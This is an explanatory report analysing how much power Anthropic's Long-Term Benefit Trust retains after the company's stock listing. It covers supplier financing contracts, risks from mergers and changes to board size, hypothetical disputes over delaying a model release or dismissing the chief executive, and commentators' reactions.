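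The staff would not always side with management either. Some work on safety, and if they believed an executive was about to release a dangerous model, their threat to leave would strengthen the trustees' position. The trustees might then win a dispute they could not have won with their directors' votes alone.

Staff opposition can also be a sign that the trustees are wrong. If nearly everyone who understands a model thinks a delay is pointless, five part-time trustees should hesitate. But many employees own stock and would gain from the release, so the trustees would need to know how much of the opposition came from technical judgement. Asking the safety staff separately and in confidence would help.

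### Investors and suppliers

Several companies that supply Anthropic's computing also finance it. The table combines contract terms Rijo found in the registration exhibits with Zinner's figures from the final prospectus.

| Company | Stake after the listing | Finance for Anthropic | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | Funding in stages | Milestones for computing capacity |
| Google | 13.4% | $30 billion, of which about $10 billion apparently remained after the listing | Google can tie it to revenue targets |
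| Broadcom | Less than 0.1%, from its November purchase | Up to $42 billion in notes that cover rent for chips | 9% interest, or 13% during a "Breach Period" |
| AMD | Less than 0.2%, from its November purchase | Up to $2.5 billion more | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips |

The Google contract could put pressure on the trustees without anyone at Google contacting them. If the directors delay a model, Anthropic may miss a revenue target, and Google may then be able to withhold money. Management could accurately tell the board that the delay would cost the company sales and up to $10 billion in funding. Outsiders can't judge how likely this is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract.

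An Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly rent by issuing notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes, and the interest is added to the debt. If Anthropic had drawn the full $42 billion, raising the interest rate from 9% to 13% would add nearly $1.7 billion to a year's interest. A board considering a long pause would have to ask whether the lost revenue might lead to a breach.

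Anthropic could pay its bills during a short delay, even if Google withheld the whole $10 billion. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together, these amounts are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026.

A pause of several years would be harder to afford. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic signed them expecting to keep growing quickly. Trustees who wanted to stop that growth would have to persuade suppliers to renegotiate, or risk bankrupting the company.

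These contracts may therefore limit the Trust more than any investor's vote does. Directors approve large commitments when there is no dispute, which then make later caution more expensive. The Class T directors could reduce the problem if, before approving a contract, they asked what it would cost Anthropic to halt a training run or hold back a model for a year.

The suppliers have reasons to show restraint. Amazon's stake was worth about $220 billion at the same valuation, far more than it could gain by forcing an early release of one model. The suppliers also compete with one another for Anthropic's business, and the contracts bind them as well as Anthropic. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

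The suppliers' shares give them little additional power because the stock is non-voting Class N, including the $26 billion of shares that seven companies bought alongside the public. Rijo reports that Amazon also caps its stake at 12%, which seems inconsistent with the 14.6% in the prospectus. The cap may apply only to certain shares or to a narrower measure of ownership, but it would not limit Amazon's influence as a supplier.

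Public investors can vote but can't outvote the founders. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would reduce the value of employees' stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. So a delay that investors disliked could cause problems with staff.

### Mergers, asset sales and new board seats

Some corporate transactions could leave the Trust's terms intact but make its power matter much less. The board has to approve most such transactions, so the trustees' protection depends largely on the directors they have elected.

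A merger could eliminate the Class T stock without the Trust's consent unless the certificate provides otherwise. Press accounts of the new certificate mention no separate vote for the Trust on mergers. Stockholders normally approve a merger by a majority of the voting power, and the founders' Class F share can supply that majority by itself.

That leaves the board's approval as the main obstacle. Four Class T directors voting together could withhold it. But if one of their seats were empty and the chief executive still had the casting vote he held before the listing, management and the founders could approve a merger that ended the Trust's power. A court might stop them if they had a personal interest in the deal.

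A sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets also needs approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the voting power. Smaller sales need approval only from the board, or from executives to whom the board has delegated the decision. This distinction works better for factories than for AI models, because Anthropic could license a copy of its best model to another company and keep using the original. Such a licence might not count as a sale of substantially all its assets, even if it had large consequences for safety.

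If the Trust's right to advance notice of model transfers survived the listing, the trustees would at least know about such a licence before Anthropic granted it.

Anthropic could also put its models into a subsidiary and distribute the subsidiary's shares to its stockholders. This usually requires only the board's approval. The Trust's share has no economic rights, so the Trust would receive nothing. The Trust would still elect most of Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic would no longer own the models, and the new company would have its own board. To prevent this, the Class T directors would have to reject the plan or insist on giving the Trust the same rights in the new company.

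The Trust is entitled to a majority of board seats regardless of the board's size, so an increase from seven seats to nine would give the Trust a fifth seat and the founders a fourth.

The founders could fill their new seat the same day. If the trustees took eight months to fill theirs, as they did to elect their first director, the board would have four directors on each side in the meantime. The Trust would lose its majority during those months, though it would keep its legal right to one.

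A Delaware company's bylaws normally set the number of directors, unless the certificate does, and stockholders can amend the bylaws. If Anthropic's bylaws set the number and an ordinary majority can change it, the founders could enlarge the board without the Class T directors' approval. Many listed companies prevent this by leaving the number to the board or requiring a supermajority. Whether or not the founders can do this, the trustees can protect themselves by keeping a list of candidates who have already agreed to serve.

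### Evidence of the Trust's influence

The public record shows that the trustees have access to Anthropic's leaders, but it contains no case of the trustees opposing them.

Kahn reports that the trustees advise the company's leaders, but he gives no example of advice that changed a decision. Anthropic's announcements sometimes call the trustees advisers and sometimes overseers, but these descriptions are weak evidence of what the trustees do because they come from the company being overseen.

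The Trust exercises real power when it elects directors, but in the known cases the trustees and management seem to have agreed. When the trustees chose Narasimhan, Anthropic wrote that he shared its conviction about AI's potential in healthcare, and Daniela Amodei praised his record. Management would probably have been happy to choose him itself. That doesn't make him a poor choice, since a good candidate can please both sides, but his election doesn't show whether the trustees would elect someone management opposed.

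Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing and securing dangerous models, also gave the Trust a role. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether a model could go ahead. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before acting on it. This gave trustees a chance to object before a release, but no right to stop it. The board had to consult the Trust before changing the policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

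The 2026 Public Benefit Report gave the trustees a place to comment publicly. In it, Anthropic assesses its own progress under five headings, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The Trust's commentary is on the last two pages before the appendix. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". The Trust's commentary reduces the need for faith only to the extent that the trustees are willing to disagree with the company's assessment in print.

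The lack of public conflict doesn't show whether the trustees are independent or timid. Stronger evidence of independence would be a director whom the trustees declined to re-elect, a release that Anthropic delayed after they objected, or a published disagreement about a safety test. The trustees could provide some evidence without revealing secrets, for example by reporting each year how often they asked for information, how often Anthropic refused, and whether it followed their formal advice.

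### A dispute over a profitable model

Imagine Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks and expects it to bring in $2 billion a month. The trustees think the company rushed its tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks, and they want three more months of testing. The delay would cost about $6 billion in revenue.

1. **The trustees have to find out in time.** They can ask for the test results under their information agreement with Anthropic, but only if they know that there is something to ask about. Management could stall by sending a summary first and the full results later.
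2. **They ask management to wait.** This is the cheapest way to succeed, since the executives might agree or offer a compromise, such as a release to a small group of customers. But they are free to refuse.
3. **The trustees take their case to the Class T directors.** At least one director has to put the question to the board. Daniela Amodei chairs it and might schedule the discussion for the next regular meeting, which could be after the release. The bylaws determine who can call a special meeting sooner.
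4. **The board votes.** With all seven seats filled, the four Class T directors can order a delay if they agree. If one of them accepts management's view, or if one seat is empty, they can't.
5. **Management carries out the order.** Executives who defy the board risk dismissal, but they can argue about which tests the order requires and when the model has passed them. The safety and risk committee would have to settle such arguments quickly.

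The trustees can replace Class T directors who refuse to act, but they can freely fill only three of their four seats, because the nominating committee can send the trustees' choice for the designated seat to an employee vote. Even without that vote, finding good candidates would take longer than three weeks, so the model would already be on sale.

The plan is most likely to fail in the first three steps, before anybody has voted. If the release date arrives while the trustees are still reading the test results, management can go ahead with the release without having to defeat them.

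The Class T directors' power also depends on what happens if the board does nothing. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring such decisions to the board. If management can release a model without a board vote, the Class T directors need a majority to stop it. If every major release needs the board's approval, management needs the majority, so three Class T directors on a board of six can block a release by voting no, unless someone can break the tie against them.

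The Class T directors could therefore greatly strengthen the Trust's position by adopting a standing rule that the board must approve the release of any model above a set level of capability. They would need a majority to pass it, so the best time to try would be when all four seats are filled and no particular release is in dispute. A later majority could repeal the rule, but not while the Class T directors voted together and held at least half of the votes.

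OpenAI has something close to this. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker adds that the chief executive, or someone he designates, otherwise decides whether a model is safe enough. So the committee, unlike Anthropic's trustees, wouldn't need to win over the whole commercial board in the weeks before a release.

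### A dispute over the chief executive

Suppose the trustees concluded that Dario Amodei had repeatedly misled the board about safety tests, and they wanted a new chief executive. They can't dismiss him themselves, so the Class T directors would have to do it.

| Step | Who must act | Who could stall | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Class T directors, probably with outside lawyers | Executives who control the records | The evidence is unclear, or management learns of the inquiry and prepares its defence |
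| Vote to dismiss him | A majority of the directors | The chair, over the date of the meeting | One Class T director disagrees, or a vacant seat leaves a tie |
| Appoint a successor | The same majority | Senior executives who refuse the job | Nobody whom the staff respect will accept |
| Keep the company running | The successor and the board | Founders, staff and suppliers | So many people threaten to leave that the directors reverse the decision |

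The dismissal needs the same four votes as a delay, but its aftermath would be much harder to manage. The obvious internal successors are the other founders, including Amodei's sister. They might refuse to serve, and an outsider would need time to win the staff's confidence. The Trust could then face all the pressures in the same week, with founders threatening to resign, researchers talking to competitors, and suppliers asking whether their contracts were safe.

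Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not take him off the board, because the founders elect three directors and the Class T directors can't remove him from a seat that the founders control. His successor would therefore report to a board that included him. He would also keep one of the seven votes on how to use the founders' share, unless leaving his job ended his membership of the Founder LLC.

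He and his allies could then ask stockholders for an override. They would need 85% of the votes, which would take weeks or months to collect. The directors would be in more danger during the first few days, when they would have to decide whether the threats to resign were serious.

The trustees' best chance would be to have ready before the vote a successor who had accepted the job, a clear account of the misconduct for staff and, if possible, a promise from the main suppliers to keep working with the company. But each person they approached could warn management. If they prepared in complete secrecy, staff would hear about the dismissal before the reasons for it, when they would be most likely to side with the founders.

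Delaying one model is therefore a more realistic use of the Trust's power than dismissing the chief executive. Staff could disagree with a three-month delay without feeling they had to choose between the trustees and the founders, and the directors could end it early if the tests went well. After a failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive, the Class T directors would probably lose their influence, and stockholders might decide to end the Trust. The threat of dismissal still has some value, because even an executive who would probably survive a vote would prefer to avoid one.

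### Reactions to the listing

When Anthropic went public, some commentators doubted that the Trust could restrain the company, while others objected that its new shareholders would have too little control over it.

Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen". He also thought choosing five people for such consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only Shah remains from that group, so this doubt now applies mostly to the successors the group chose and the habits it passed on.

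In an Associated Press article by Barbara Ortutay, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Experts in the same article thought that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. This makes the trustees' task harder, because they can't easily show that management has neglected the mission if management also defines what counts as success.

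A comparison with OpenAI can support either side. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar, worried that many directors of OpenAI's controlling foundation also sit on the board of its commercial company, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees are separate from its board, so they are less exposed to that temptation, but they have no committee that can halt a release. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who left the Trust in 2024, joined the OpenAI foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board.

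People who viewed the company from an investor's perspective made the opposite complaint. Kahn cites critics who thought that the Trust and the founders' extra votes would together leave public stockholders little say over strategy. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch made the same point about most major decisions, including who sits on the board. Popular AI acknowledged that the structure might protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objected that it left decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses to a small group, which buying shares or a subscription would not change.

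Both complaints can be correct. After the listing, public stockholders could not outvote the founders, and the founders could not choose most of the board. An investor can reasonably fear that nobody will stop the founders from making a bad business decision, while someone worried about AI risk fears that nobody will stop a dangerous one. Giving public investors more votes would help prevent bad business decisions but could make dangerous ones more likely, because those investors would often prefer an earlier release.

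Investors still bought about $81 billion of shares in the public offering, before the banks exercised their option to buy more. The stock closed its second day of trading at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price. Buyers may have trusted the founders, expected that the trustees would never cost them much money, or cared more about growth than governance.

Investors' patience may matter soon. The Irish Times expected Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market "asking investors for patience as it burns billions of dollars". Mowshowitz disagreed, calling the company profitable and citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If he is right and the profits last, the trustees will find it easier to insist on an expensive delay, because Anthropic won't need more money from investors while explaining to them why a finished model is not on sale.
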